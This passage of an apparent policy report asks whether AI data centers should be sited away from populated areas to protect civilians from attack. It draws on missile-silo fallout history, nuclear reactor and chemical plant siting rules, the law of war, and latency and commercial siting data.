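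Fallout weakens quickly at first and then slowly. The dose per hour drops about sixteenfold for every tenfold increase in time since the explosion. Suppose one megaton's worth of fresh fission products settles evenly over 1,000 square miles. Ten hours after the explosion, a person in the open would receive 250 rems an hour. A dose of about 450 rems over a few days kills half the people who receive it. The rate falls to 15 rems an hour after four days and to 1 rem an hour after 40 days. But on the fourth day, 40% of the total dose from hour ten onward is still to come. This is why the Pentagon's assumption about 30 days in a shelter made so much difference.

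The death toll also depends on the wind, which nobody can plan a missile field around. Philippe simulated the same attack with the actual weather of each day in 2021. Estimated deaths were 340,000 for 1 July and 4.6 million for 2 December, with an average of 1.4 million over the year.

Remote siting still greatly reduced the number of people an attack would have killed near each silo. For military targets near populated places, the Pentagon calculated 50,000 to 100,000 deaths from blast alone for each one-megaton warhead exploding in the air. An attack on a thousand silos in the suburbs would therefore have killed far more people than an attack on a thousand silos on the plains. But destroying the remote silos would have taken so many ground-level explosions that the total deaths would still have been in the millions.

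### What residents heard, and whether they agreed

People near the silos usually knew about the missiles. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* quotes Gene Williams, who grew up in the 1960s on a farm with a missile and always knew that its power "could end the world". Residents heard much less about what an attack would do to them.

When the Tucson missile sites were announced in 1960, Colonel William Bacon said the Air Force had thoroughly studied the fallout from a possible attack. According to This Is Tucson, James McDonald, a physicist and meteorologist at the University of Arizona, founded the Committee Against Ringing Tucson with Titans and warned the city council that the prevailing winds would carry fallout from the silos into the city. The Air Force built all eighteen silos despite his warning.

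Sixty years later, the Air Force published more than 3,000 pages on the environmental effects of Sentinel. The report covers new utility corridors and communications towers but, as Philippe points out, not what would happen to nearby communities if someone attacked the missiles. The Federal Emergency Management Agency has also stopped publishing nationwide assessments of the risk from nuclear attack. In its 1990 guide, the agency had warned that no part of the country was free from the danger of deadly radiation.

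The Brown Institute for Media Innovation's *Under the Nuclear Cloud* maps the average fallout risk along with silos, American Indian reservations and the locations of public hearings. Hearings give residents a chance to object, but people cannot meaningfully accept a risk that officials leave out of the documents. Most of those at risk, including people in Minnesota, Iowa and several Canadian provinces, live far from any hearing.

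*The Missile Plains* reports that the Air Force tried to avoid reservation land when it built its Minuteman sites. Even so, New Town, North Dakota, on the Fort Berthold reservation, has 14 silos within 20 miles.

There is a decent case for asking rural communities to host targets. Fewer people would die in an attack, and the host region may get something in return, such as jobs. Missile silo construction around Minot, North Dakota, employed 6,000 workers at its peak. But hosting a target puts each resident in more danger. If a government moves a target from a city of 500,000 people to a county of 5,000, it exposes 99% fewer people, but it puts the county's residents at risk because there are so few of them.

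A government that puts a missile in a thinly populated county to limit deaths would be happy if no enemy ever aimed at it. Under the sponge argument, however, the silos are useful because an enemy aims at them, so the danger to the people nearby is part of the plan. Exposing people to that danger on purpose seems much harder to justify without their agreement.

### What carries over to data centers

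A conventional missile or drone attack on a data center would not repeat the biggest failure of remote silos, because it would leave no radioactive cloud. People a few dozen miles away should be safe from the explosion itself. Even a nuclear attacker would have little need for a ground-level burst, because data centers are not built to survive a nearby nuclear explosion. That could change if states began to bury them, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect underground construction to take three to five times as long and cost far more.

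The loss of a remote data center's services can still harm people far away who depend on them. Wind, shelters, and the building's distance from the nearest town don't affect this harm.

Data centers would also absorb very few of an attacker's missiles. A country might have ten giant AI campuses, and if each took five missiles to disable, the attacker would use only 50. Remote siting therefore has to be justified by the lives it saves near the site rather than by any weapons it draws away from cities.

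The history of the silos also shows the risk of relying on good intentions. The Air Force chose empty land when range, cost and warning time favored it, but put Titan missiles around Tucson when using an existing base was more convenient. Governments that want data centers away from people will probably need a rule that still applies when a site near a city is cheaper. They should also tell each host community why it was chosen, which the Air Force did not do in its report on Sentinel.

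## How do siting rules for dangerous plants set a distance from people?

Regulators usually start by assuming an accident in which a certain amount of something harmful escapes from the plant. They calculate how much would reach a person at each distance, and keep people out of the area where the harm would be unacceptable. Some also limit how many people may live in the wider area. The American rules for nuclear reactors are a good example because regulators have been revising them since 1950.

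### A distance based on power

In 1950 a safety committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission proposed a formula for the zone around a reactor in which nobody should live:

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

*R* is the radius of the zone in miles and *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A research reactor of 1,000 kilowatts would need a radius of about a third of a mile. A large modern power reactor produces about 3,000,000 kilowatts (3,000 megawatts) of heat. The square root of 3,000,000 is about 1,732, so the radius would be about 17 miles.

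The zone's radius grows with the square root of the reactor's power, so its area grows in proportion to the power. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat would need about 940 square miles of empty land, a little less than the land area of Rhode Island. It would generate roughly 1,000 megawatts of electricity, about as much as the largest AI campus uses.

The formula was meant for reactors with no containment building, the thick steel or concrete shell that now surrounds most power reactors. Electricity companies wanted plants near their customers and could not keep hundreds of square miles empty around each one. So they added containment buildings, and regulators let them put plants closer to people.

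### How containment replaced distance

The trade between distance and engineering is easiest to see in a simplified equation for the radiation dose a person would receive at distance *r*:

dose = *M* × *f* × *L* × *d*(*r*)

*M* is the amount of radioactive material in the reactor, *f* is the share that escapes from the fuel, and *L* is the share of the escaped material that leaks out of the building. The term *d*(*r*) is the dose a person at distance *r* would get from each unit that leaks, and it falls with distance as the wind spreads the material out. If a regulator fixes the highest acceptable dose, a tighter building (a smaller *L*) allows a shorter distance.

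The Atomic Energy Commission wrote this approach into federal regulations in 1962, as Part 100 of the nuclear rules. The text is in the eCFR's *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. An applicant has to assume a large release inside the containment building, take the building's expected leak rate and the local weather, and work out three distances:

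- The exclusion area is the land immediately around the reactor, where the owner can order everyone out. A person who stood at its edge for the first two hours of the accident must not receive more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 300 rem to the thyroid, where the body concentrates iodine.
- The low population zone surrounds the exclusion area. The same limits apply at its outer edge, but for a person who stays there the whole time the radioactive cloud is passing.
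- The population center distance is the distance to the nearest sizeable town, now defined as a densely populated center of more than about 25,000 people. It has to exceed the radius of the low population zone by at least a third.

For example, if the low population zone extends three miles, the edge of the nearest town of that size must be at least four miles away. Regulators measure to where people start living, because a city's legal boundary may include empty land or leave out suburbs. They can also require more distance from a very large city, where small doses to millions of people add up.

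The limit of 25 rem is about one-eighteenth of the dose that kills half the people who receive it. The assumed release is severe. According to *Advanced Reactor Siting Policy Considerations*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study (Belles, Flanagan and colleagues, 2019), analysts licensing the older American reactors assumed that all of the radioactive noble gases and a quarter of the iodine were immediately available to leak from the containment building. They also assumed the building leaked at its maximum permitted rate for a day and at half that rate afterwards.

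These calculations were less objective than they look. When the Atomic Energy Commission published a method for working out the distances in March 1962, it noted that the results were generally consistent with the sites it was already approving. The method more or less reproduced the judgments the Commission's experts had already made about which sites were acceptable.

Despite the numbers, companies still proposed sites in the middle of cities. In December 1962 Consolidated Edison applied to build a large reactor in Queens, across the East River from Manhattan, and argued that engineered safeguards would make it safe. It withdrew the application in 1964, after strong public opposition and before the Commission had decided.

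The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor safety in 1975. According to the NRC, one of its task forces found in 1979 that letting good engineering make up for a poor site had improved designs but made isolation less of a priority. The task force recommended siting requirements that did not depend on a plant's design. When the NRC later asked the public about separating siting requirements from plant design, it received 20 letters on the question, 16 from the nuclear industry and four from environmental groups. Almost all of them opposed the idea.

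A short distance protects people only from harm that doesn't travel far. Belles and colleagues summarise a 1982 study by Sandia National Laboratories, which found that an exclusion zone of one or two miles could greatly reduce early injuries and deaths from smaller accidents. In a very large meltdown, the zone would probably make little difference unless it was enormous. Emergency measures could significantly reduce early deaths and injuries.

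### A limit on the number of people nearby

The 1962 zones protect each individual from a high dose, but they do not clearly limit how many people live a little further out. In 1975 the NRC's staff began using numerical guidelines for this. The current version is in the NRC's *General Site Suitability Criteria for Nuclear Power Stations* (2024). The average population density within any distance of the reactor up to 20 miles should preferably be no more than 500 people per square mile when the NRC approves the site and for about five years afterwards.

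Because the limit applies at every distance, it allows few people close to the reactor and many more further away:

| Distance from the reactor | Area of the circle | Most people allowed inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 3.1 square miles | 1,600 |
| 5 miles | 79 square miles | 39,000 |
| 10 miles | 314 square miles | 157,000 |
| 20 miles | 1,257 square miles | 628,000 |

A site can meet this limit without being very remote. The limit is more than five times the average population density of the United States, and it doesn't count people living more than 20 miles away. A city of 600,000 could be just inside the 20-mile circle if the rest of the circle were nearly empty.

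The guideline is also not binding. The NRC may accept a site somewhat above 500 if it has other advantages, such as a lower earthquake risk or shorter power lines. The NRC expects the population around a running plant to grow and does not treat growth alone as a reason to restrict the plant or refuse to renew its license.

Stargate Abilene, the AI campus in Texas, would easily meet the 20-mile part of this test. Abilene's 125,000 people average about 100 per square mile across the 20-mile circle. Even if they all lived within ten miles of the campus, the average within that smaller circle would be about 400. The campus could still fail at shorter distances, depending on how close it is to denser neighborhoods.

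### Exceptions for smaller reactors

The NRC has been loosening these rules for new kinds of reactors, many of which are much smaller than today's and would release less radioactive material in an accident. Some developers want to put them beside factories that need heat, or on the sites of old coal plants. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that campaigns for nuclear power, argues in *Advanced Nuclear Needs Modern Siting Regulations* that the NRC must reconsider its population density criteria for such designs.

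The NRC's 2024 guide already offers an alternative. The developer calculates how far from the reactor a person could receive 1 rem in the 30 days after an accident, doubles that distance, and applies the limit of 500 people per square mile only within it. If the 1-rem distance is one mile, the test covers a two-mile radius and allows about 6,300 people there. It would allow a city of a million just beyond two miles, although the separate rule about population centers would still apply.

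Newer rules in the eCFR's *Siting Requirements*, in force by August 2026, do not always require a developer to meet even the population center distance. The NRC can instead accept a site after comparing its risks to society with its benefits.

The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, would extend this comparison to the agency's older siting rules. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the NRC would keep its general preference for thinly populated areas. But the agency has not yet written the guidance on how to compare risks with benefits, so it is unclear how much weight that preference will carry. The proposal was probably still pending in late October, since *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the first major reactor rule completed under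 the same presidential order came out that month and dealt with test data.

A shorter distance is reasonable for a reactor that would release less radioactive material. Accepting a denser site because the electricity is valuable is different, because that value doesn't make the people nearby any safer.

### Chemical plants in Europe

The European Union regulates a much wider range of hazards under the Seveso III directive of 2012, named after an Italian town contaminated with dioxin from a chemical plant in 1976. The directive covers sites that hold more than a listed quantity of a dangerous substance. Governments must keep appropriate safety distances between these sites and homes or public places, but the directive gives no figures in miles or meters, so each country works out its own.

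Britain has kept its version of these rules since leaving the EU. Its Health and Safety Executive sets as many as three zones around a site, often based on the chance that a person at a given spot would receive a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or poison in a year. That chance is 10 in a million at the edge of the inner zone, 1 in a million at the edge of the middle zone and 0.3 in a million at the edge of the outer zone. The agency generally advises against new housing in the inner zone and against new schools and hospitals in both the inner and middle zones.

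This approach has a big advantage over the American reactor rules because planners can still control what others build near the plant after it opens. Britain does something similar for nuclear sites. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Land Use Planning and the Siting of Nuclear Installations*, the government has kept new nuclear plants out of areas above certain population densities since the 1960s, and inspectors advise on new development around existing ones. A remote data center would need the same protection, because housing for its own workers could gradually turn the area into a town.

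An AI data center could already come under the Seveso rules because of the diesel stored for its backup generators. The lowest threshold for diesel is 2,500 tonnes. A generator burns very roughly 0.22 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, so a 1,000-megawatt campus that backed up its entire load would reach the threshold by storing about 11 hours of fuel. But the safety distance would be based on a fuel fire, and an attack could harm people much further away.

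### What a rule for data centers would have to assume

No government appears to have published a rule that keeps AI data centers a set distance from people in case of attack, although a local or classified one could exist. The law of war also has requirements about military targets, but they are much less precise. Some American counties require data centers to be a few hundred feet from homes, mostly because of noise.

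Regulators could not simply copy the reactor rules, because those rules are about accidents. The United States deliberately left enemy attack out of its reactor requirements. In the 1960s an objector argued that the planned Turkey Point reactors in Florida should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission disagreed, and in 1967 it adopted a rule that reactor owners do not have to design against attacks by a foreign enemy, because it considered defending against them the government's job. Owners do have to guard against armed saboteurs.

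Building a plant 30 miles from the nearest town doesn't make an accident such as a valve failure more likely, but it may make an attacker more willing to strike.

A data center contains nothing comparable to a reactor's radioactive material. It may have diesel and batteries that can burn, but in an attack, most of the danger to people farther away comes from the weapon. Regulators would therefore have to decide which weapons to plan for and how far they might miss.

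Engineers describe a weapon's accuracy by its circular error probable, *c*, the distance from the aim point within which half the weapons land. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large in every direction, the chance that a weapon lands more than *x* away is:

(1/2)^((*x*/*c*)²)

An accurate missile with a *c* of 10 meters is extremely unlikely to miss by more than 50 meters. Of crude missiles with a *c* of 500 meters, about one in 16 lands more than a kilometer from the target and about one in 1,300 lands more than a mile away. The safety distance would be an allowance for such misses plus the distance at which the explosion is dangerous.

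The formula covers only ordinary aiming errors. A drone with jammed navigation or a missile damaged by air defenses could come down many miles away. Regulators planning for a nuclear weapon would need a far larger distance and would also have to consider fallout.

### A possible population test

A simple test for conventional attacks could borrow its structure from the reactor rules. The figures here are only illustrations:

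1. No homes within one mile of the buildings.
2. An average of no more than 100 people per square mile within any distance up to five miles, which allows about 7,900 people in the five-mile circle.
3. No densely populated center of more than 25,000 people within ten miles.

Stargate Abilene and Colossus 2, which is in Memphis, would fail the third condition. A government that adopted this test would need to control later building around data centers and decide what to do about those that already fail.

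Fixed limits like these are easy to check but can favor the wrong site. A better measure, though harder to calculate, would be the number of people an attack would be expected to kill or injure. An analyst multiplies the number of people at each distance by each person's chance of being hurt, then adds up the results. Suppose 300 people live half a mile from one site, and each has a 2% chance of death or serious injury in an attack. The expected number of casualties is six. It is also six at a second site where nobody lives within two miles but 60,000 people live just beyond that, each with a 0.01% chance. A rule about the nearest home would favor the second site, and a rule about total population would favor the first.

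Either version should count workers. The NRC counts people who work or spend leisure time near a reactor, weighted by the share of their time they spend there. On that basis, 6,000 construction workers on 50-hour weeks would count as about 1,800 residents. But an attack during a shift would endanger all of them at once, so regulators should also consider the largest number of people likely to be present.

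The test would not cover harm to distant people who lose services, since a campus could pass all three conditions and still host the records of a hospital 500 miles away. Regulators could deal with this separately by asking what else runs on the site before they approve it. The test would also not cover people living near a power station that supplies the campus from a distance, unless regulators applied it there too.

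The old reactor rules are directly relevant if a data center is beside a nuclear power station. Amazon is developing a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A missile aimed at a campus like that could miss and hit the reactor or its cooling equipment, which could cause a dangerous release of radioactive material. The NRC requires applicants to consider accidents at industrial and military sites near a proposed reactor. But its new exceptions would let some small reactors, which AI companies might want beside their data centers, be built closer to cities because an accident would release so little. Before regulators apply those shorter distances next to a likely target, they should work out what a deliberate attack could release.

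## Does the law of war require a state to build military targets away from civilians?

The law of war requires a state to keep military targets out of densely populated areas as far as feasible, but it sets no minimum distance. The main rule is Article 58 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The rule covers an AI data center if the armed forces use it or plan to. Many of the campuses that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind may not meet that condition.

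### What Article 58 asks of a defender

Most rules about attacks apply to the attacker. Article 58 applies to the defender, and lawyers call the steps it requires "passive precautions". Eric Jensen, in *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas*, observes that scholars have written much less about them than about the attacker's duties. The article has three clauses:

- Under clause (a), a state must try to move civilians and their property away from military objectives, meaning objects that an enemy may lawfully attack. This doesn't permit it to deport people from territory it occupies, which the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids.
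- Under clause (b), it must avoid placing military objectives "within or near densely populated areas".
- Under clause (c), it must take "the other necessary precautions" to protect civilians from the dangers of military operations. Bomb shelters are a traditional example.

Clause (b) is the closest the law comes to requiring remote siting. Clause (a) matters more once a site exists, when a government might buy out the nearest homes. Clause (c) can apply to what runs inside the building. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that putting military data and AI models on a shared commercial cloud makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target, so keeping military and civilian systems apart could be one of the necessary precautions under clause (c).

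The words "to the maximum extent feasible" limit all three clauses. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, explains that a state need only do what is practicable in the circumstances, which include the success of its military operations. A government can therefore argue that military need limits what it must do. When Austria and Switzerland joined the Protocol, they said they would apply clauses (a) and (b) subject to the needs of national defense.

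That excuse is weaker for a site that trains AI models. Armed forces prefer to have computing power close to where they use it because delays in sending data can matter in fast operations, but training takes months, and a few extra milliseconds during it make no difference to the army that will use the model. A government would struggle to explain why a campus for training military AI had to be in a suburb, especially since companies already build some of the largest campuses well away from big cities.

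A state that ignores Article 58 doesn't risk much. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to use human shields but not to put a barracks in a crowded district.

### The United States and other states outside the treaty

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Israel and Iran are not parties either, but China, Russia and Ukraine are. So of the two main rivals in the proposal, only China has a treaty duty under Article 58. The American duty comes from customary law, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

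In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps interpret it, published a study of customary rules. Three of them closely follow Article 58. Each side must take all feasible precautions to protect its civilians from the effects of attacks, avoid locating military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and move civilians away from such objectives. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual has a section on a defender's precautions, which Just Security cites next to the ICRC's general rule, so the United States doesn't reject the basic idea.

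The customary rule may be slightly narrower than the treaty. Clause (c) covers dangers from "military operations", while the ICRC's general rule covers "the effects of attacks". Hackers can disable a computer system without physically damaging anything, and some lawyers would not call that an attack. In *Taking care against the computer*, McKenzie and Massingham favor a broad reading of Article 58 that covers such operations. They also suggest that clause (b) could apply to crowded computer networks. That reading is strained, because "densely populated" most naturally refers to people, but clause (c) leads to much the same result.

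### Does the duty apply in peacetime?

Article 58 applies to "the Parties to the conflict", which suggests that the duty begins only once a conflict exists. Under that reading, clause (b) would have almost no effect on where states put buildings, since a government that waited for war could truthfully say that moving a campus was no longer feasible.

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol takes the wider view, advising governments to consider in peacetime where to put permanent sites, and not to build a barracks or ammunition store in the middle of a town. McKenzie and Massingham also expect most precautions for digital infrastructure to be taken before any fighting. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) write in *Data Centers at War* that where a state puts its data centers in peacetime, and how well it protects them, may decide how much danger civilians are in once a war starts.

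In an August 2026 post on the ICRC's blog, Gabija Grigaitė applied this reasoning to Lithuania's choice of a site for a large military training area. The armed forces had compared seven sites and selected Kapčiamiestis, near the borders with Poland and Belarus. They considered how many people lived inside each site, and the chosen site reportedly contained twelve residential buildings and one commercial building. But the defense ministry's explanation of the draft law did not cover how many people lived just outside the boundary or whether power, water or medical facilities were nearby. Parliament added environmental provisions and passed the law without addressing these omissions.

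Grigaitė finds no rule in the law of war that sets a fixed distance between military targets and civilians. She argues that a state deciding where to build should weigh the surrounding population, the weapons an enemy would probably use, and the services civilians need to survive. She criticizes Lithuania for failing to show that it had considered these factors, but doesn't accuse it of breaking the law.

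A government could easily make the same mistake with a data center by checking only for people living inside the fence. Nobody lives inside the fence of a typical campus, so a site right beside a city would pass. The American guideline for nuclear reactors avoids this problem because it covers the population up to 20 miles away.

There is a good case for a peacetime duty, but the duty is to consider civilians and do what is practicable, which leaves a government wide discretion. Grigaitė's argument also concerns a training area, which is plainly a military objective, so it is harder to apply to a commercial data center, which usually isn't one.

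### When does a commercial data center become a military objective?

Article 52 of the Protocol sets a two-part test for whether an object is a military target, and the United States accepts this test as customary law. First, the object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, use or purpose (meaning intended future use). Second, destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either part is civilian, and nobody may target it, however few people live nearby.

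A commercial data center isn't inherently military, so arguments over whether it is a military target are usually about its use and purpose. According to Just Security's analysis of the Amazon attacks, a site contributes to military action if it stores military intelligence, supports operational planning or runs military AI, but not if it holds only personnel files on park rangers. The particular building has to serve the armed forces, so a military contract with the company that owns it isn't enough. A data center also doesn't qualify just because it once trained a model that an army now runs somewhere else.

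These limits are hard to apply to AI because one model can have both civilian and military users. The same analysis cites reports that American forces kept using Anthropic's Claude during the 2026 war with Iran, presumably on Amazon's machines. Some Amazon data centers may therefore have been military objectives while most were not, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell which.

Lawyers disagree about how much evidence of future military use an attacker needs. In Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, Michael Schmitt requires information reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object for military ends. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach at West Point, set a lower bar in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They think a contract for military use can be enough evidence of intent, and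 that privately owned servers whose capabilities suit a military need could also qualify as lawful targets before any army has used them.

Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that any data center is a target. But exceptional processing power defines an AI data center, so their reading could make much of the industry a lawful target. Schmitt's stricter test seems better, because almost anything could be a target if the mere possibility of military use were enough.

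Backups cause a similar dispute. Suppose an army keeps the same files at three data centers and an enemy destroys one of them. Alcala and Nasu doubt that the strike would always give the attacker the military advantage the law requires. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), holds that an attacker should assess the advantage without regard to backups. Just Security's analysis concludes that the advantage is definite but small, and therefore justifies less harm to civilians.

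The United States also takes a broader view than most states of what contributes to military action, including industries that pay for an enemy's war, such as oil exports. Schmitt and most other commentators reject this because the link to the fighting is too remote. The United States might come to regret its position, since a rival could use the same argument to justify attacking profitable American data centers.

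After Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in 2026, Iranian state television said the aim was to identify their role in supporting enemy forces. But an attacker has to establish that role before it strikes. Just Security's analysis found no public evidence that any armed force was using the sites, and concluded that the strikes were unlawful if no armed force was using them or almost certain to do so. Moffett and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, went further and called the strikes likely war crimes. They thought there was too little information to say the same of that year's American and Israeli strikes on data centers in Tehran.

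*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (2026), by Marko Milanovic and Schmitt in Just Security, examines the Russian and Ukrainian justifications for attacking data centers. Kyiv described its October strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications sites, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026) by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University and Oxford. Retaliation cannot make a civilian data center a lawful target here, because both countries are parties to the Protocol, which bans reprisals against civilian objects. Each data center still has to meet the ordinary test.

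SMEX, a digital rights group, says data centers should never be lawful targets. Existing law does not exempt them. A data center that an army is using to choose targets is a military objective, even if most of the center's customers are civilians.

### Which civilian harm counts?

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack on a military objective if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as striking when fewer workers are present.

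Reverberating effects, the harm that follows indirectly from an attack, do count if they are foreseeable and involve death, injury or physical damage. Schmitt gives the example of a power cut that interrupts hospital care and water purification. But much of the harm from losing a data center is of other kinds, and the law protects people less well against those. Most of the legal positions below come from Just Security's analysis of the Amazon attacks:

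| Harm from an attack on a data center | Does it count in proportionality? | Does remote siting reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries among neighbors | Yes | Yes |
| Deaths and injuries among civilian staff | Yes, unless they are directly participating in hostilities | No |
| Deaths of patients at a distant hospital that loses its systems | Yes, if foreseeable | No |
| Destruction of civilian servers in a building that the military also uses | Disputed: the ICRC counts it, the United States and Israel do not | No |
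| Loss of civilian data | Disputed | No |
| Failure of civilian systems without physical harm | Unsettled | No |
| Loss of access to bank accounts | No, unless it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger | No |

An attacker often can't foresee how striking a data center will harm people far away, because cloud companies rarely reveal which services run at which site. Schmitt explains that an attacker has to assess each building on a campus separately, so if the military uses only one, the others remain civilian and damage to them counts as civilian harm.

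Remote siting affects what an attacker may lawfully do. Suppose that destroying a military data center would offer the same military advantage wherever it stood. In a suburb, the strike would kill about 200 neighbors, which might be excessive relative to that advantage. In a desert, it would kill no neighbors and would probably be lawful, unless the harm to staff and the harm farther away made it excessive. So a state that follows Article 58 makes its own military data centers easier to attack lawfully. The drafters accepted this because the article is meant to protect civilians, not military objectives.

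### If the defender leaves civilians in the way

If a state builds a military data center in a city, an attacker must still weigh the expected civilian deaths and take precautions, since the residents did not choose the site. Article 51 of the Protocol explicitly applies this principle to human shields. If one side uses them, the other still has all its duties toward civilians.

The ban on human shields forbids a state to use the presence or movement of civilians to protect a military objective from attack. A state breaks the ban only if it intends the civilians to provide that protection. A company that builds in a suburb because the power lines are there isn't using human shields, although the government may be neglecting its duties under Article 58 if the site is military. But a government does break the ban if it puts military chips in a city because an enemy would hesitate to bomb them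 there. Remote siting by one side could tempt its rival to do this, and the motive would be hard to prove if the city also offered good power and data connections.

Moffett and Travers worry about a "digital shield", in which an army runs its software on the same infrastructure as hospitals and schools. The ban on human shields probably doesn't cover most of this, because it concerns the location of people rather than their data. Clause (c) of Article 58 fits better. They also compare a military data center to a munitions factory, and say a state may not put one in a residential area. The comparison is useful, but it makes the rule sound absolute, when Article 58 requires only what is feasible.

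### Does building far away concede that the site is a target?

A government that follows the advice of Hendrycks and colleagues could weaken its own legal position. Clause (b) covers only military objectives, so officials who say they are putting a commercial data center in the desert to comply with it partly concede that the site is a military objective or will become one. An attacker could quote them as evidence of the site's purpose. On Alcala and Nasu's reading, the attacker might not need much more evidence than that statement and the power of the site's chips.

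The government concedes less if it relies on clause (c), which covers the dangers of military operations in general, including mistakes and unlawful attacks. After the strikes on Amazon, any government has reason to fear for data centers that no army uses, and a government can expect an enemy to attack a building without itself planning to use the building for war. The attacker would still have to show a definite military advantage, and the prevailing view is that an object counts as civilian in case of doubt.

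How a government words its siting rule will probably matter more than where the data centers are built. A rule that covers only data centers "vital to national defense" would give an enemy a list of targets. Officials would reveal almost nothing about military plans if they instead applied the rule to every data center above 100 megawatts and justified it on grounds of public safety.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction has a larger legal problem, because a kinetic attack under it would probably come in peacetime. The attacker would first need a justification under the UN Charter, which forbids the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. The data center would then have to qualify as a military objective. On Schmitt's test, a guess about what a company's model might later do for an army is not enough, although a rival could argue that superintelligence would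 be the most powerful military technology ever built. Without better evidence, the attack would be unlawful even if the data center was 100 miles from the nearest town.

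## Do governments and companies have reasons to build AI data centers far from people?

Companies often have reasons to build far from people, mainly because they can get electricity and land sooner there. Governments have more mixed reasons, because moving a data center out of a city makes the residents safer but might also make an enemy more willing to bomb the data center.

### What companies look for in a site

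Power is usually the most important factor in choosing a site. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, describes grid capacity as the main constraint on siting, because a large AI campus needs hundreds of megawatts quickly. Fiber-optic connections matter nearly as much, especially for services whose users notice delay. Developers also want water for cooling, cheap land, fast permits and a low risk of floods and earthquakes, though they often accept a dry site if it has power.

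Taxes matter too. Data Center Frontier's trade-press article *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus* reports that 38 states offer tax incentives for data centers. Permanent staffing is less of a constraint, since even the largest sites typically employ fewer than 150 people full-time.

Power and land are reasons to build in the countryside, while fiber, suppliers and skilled workers are reasons to build in cities. Ma cites studies in which metropolitan areas often rank best when all factors are considered.

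### How far can the chips be from their users?

Distance from people hardly matters for training, because nobody is waiting for an instant answer. The Uptime Institute (2026), a data center research firm, calls the delay on outside networks irrelevant.

Everyday services are less flexible about distance. Light travels about 125 miles per millisecond in fiber-optic cable, so every 60 miles or so adds a millisecond to a round trip. Indirect cable routes and network equipment add more delay. The figures below come from Microsoft's *Azure network latency*, *Availability Zones* from Amazon's cloud business (AWS), and China Daily's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026).

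| Connection or requirement | Typical delay |
|---|---|
| Virginia to Iowa and back, between Microsoft data centers | 29 milliseconds |
| Virginia to California and back, between Microsoft data centers | 70 to 74 milliseconds |
| Hami, in China's far northwest, to Chongqing | About 50 milliseconds |
| Limit for telemedicine and self-driving cars, according to China Daily | 30 milliseconds |
| AWS sites that keep identical copies of data in step | Under 10 milliseconds |

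A payment might need 20 exchanges with a database, one after another, so a delay of 70 milliseconds on each would add up to 1.4 seconds. China Daily reports that web access, online shopping and gaming have to stay in the east of China because of such delays.

A chatbot is easier to move, because the model takes much longer to answer than the data takes to travel. In *WANSpec*, Martin and Dogar (2026) timed more than 900,000 short requests to an AI model on Amazon's cloud. The nearest data centers usually replied fastest, but at three busy locations the slowest 5% of requests took so long that another continent would have been quicker, probably because of queues. Tasks differ in how much delay they can tolerate (*AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, 2026), so companies could move only some of this work a long way.

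But a site 50 miles outside a city is far enough to spare the city from a conventional attack on the data center, and the extra distance adds less than a millisecond to a round trip if the cable is fairly direct. AWS already puts data centers that work together up to 60 miles apart. So delay is a poor reason to keep even most everyday services inside a city.

### Where companies are building now

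Data center construction in the United States is shifting toward rural areas without any government requiring it. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Seets and Radde, 2026), found that 87% of operating data centers are in urban areas but 67% of planned ones are in rural areas. About 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center. The roughly 1,500 planned sites would raise that share to only 42%, partly because many are near existing ones.

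A data center classed as rural here may still be near a city, because the Census Bureau counts everything outside an urban area as rural, including a field just past the last suburb. The analysis also covers data centers of every kind and counts each one equally, regardless of size.

The largest AI campuses show how much the surroundings vary. The power figures are Epoch AI's projections for the finished sites, and the populations are approximate:

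| Campus | Planned computing power | People nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | In Mount Pleasant (27,000 people), next to Racine (77,000) |
| Amazon and Anthropic, New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,925 MW | Beside a town of 1,900, with South Bend (100,000) starting roughly ten miles away |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 MW | In a parish of 20,000 people, about 30 miles from Monroe (under 50,000) |
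| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,531 MW | In Memphis (just over 600,000) |

Only Hyperion is clearly more than ten miles from any town of 25,000 people, one condition of the illustrative population test for data centers. New Carlisle is borderline, and Fairwater and Colossus 2 fail.

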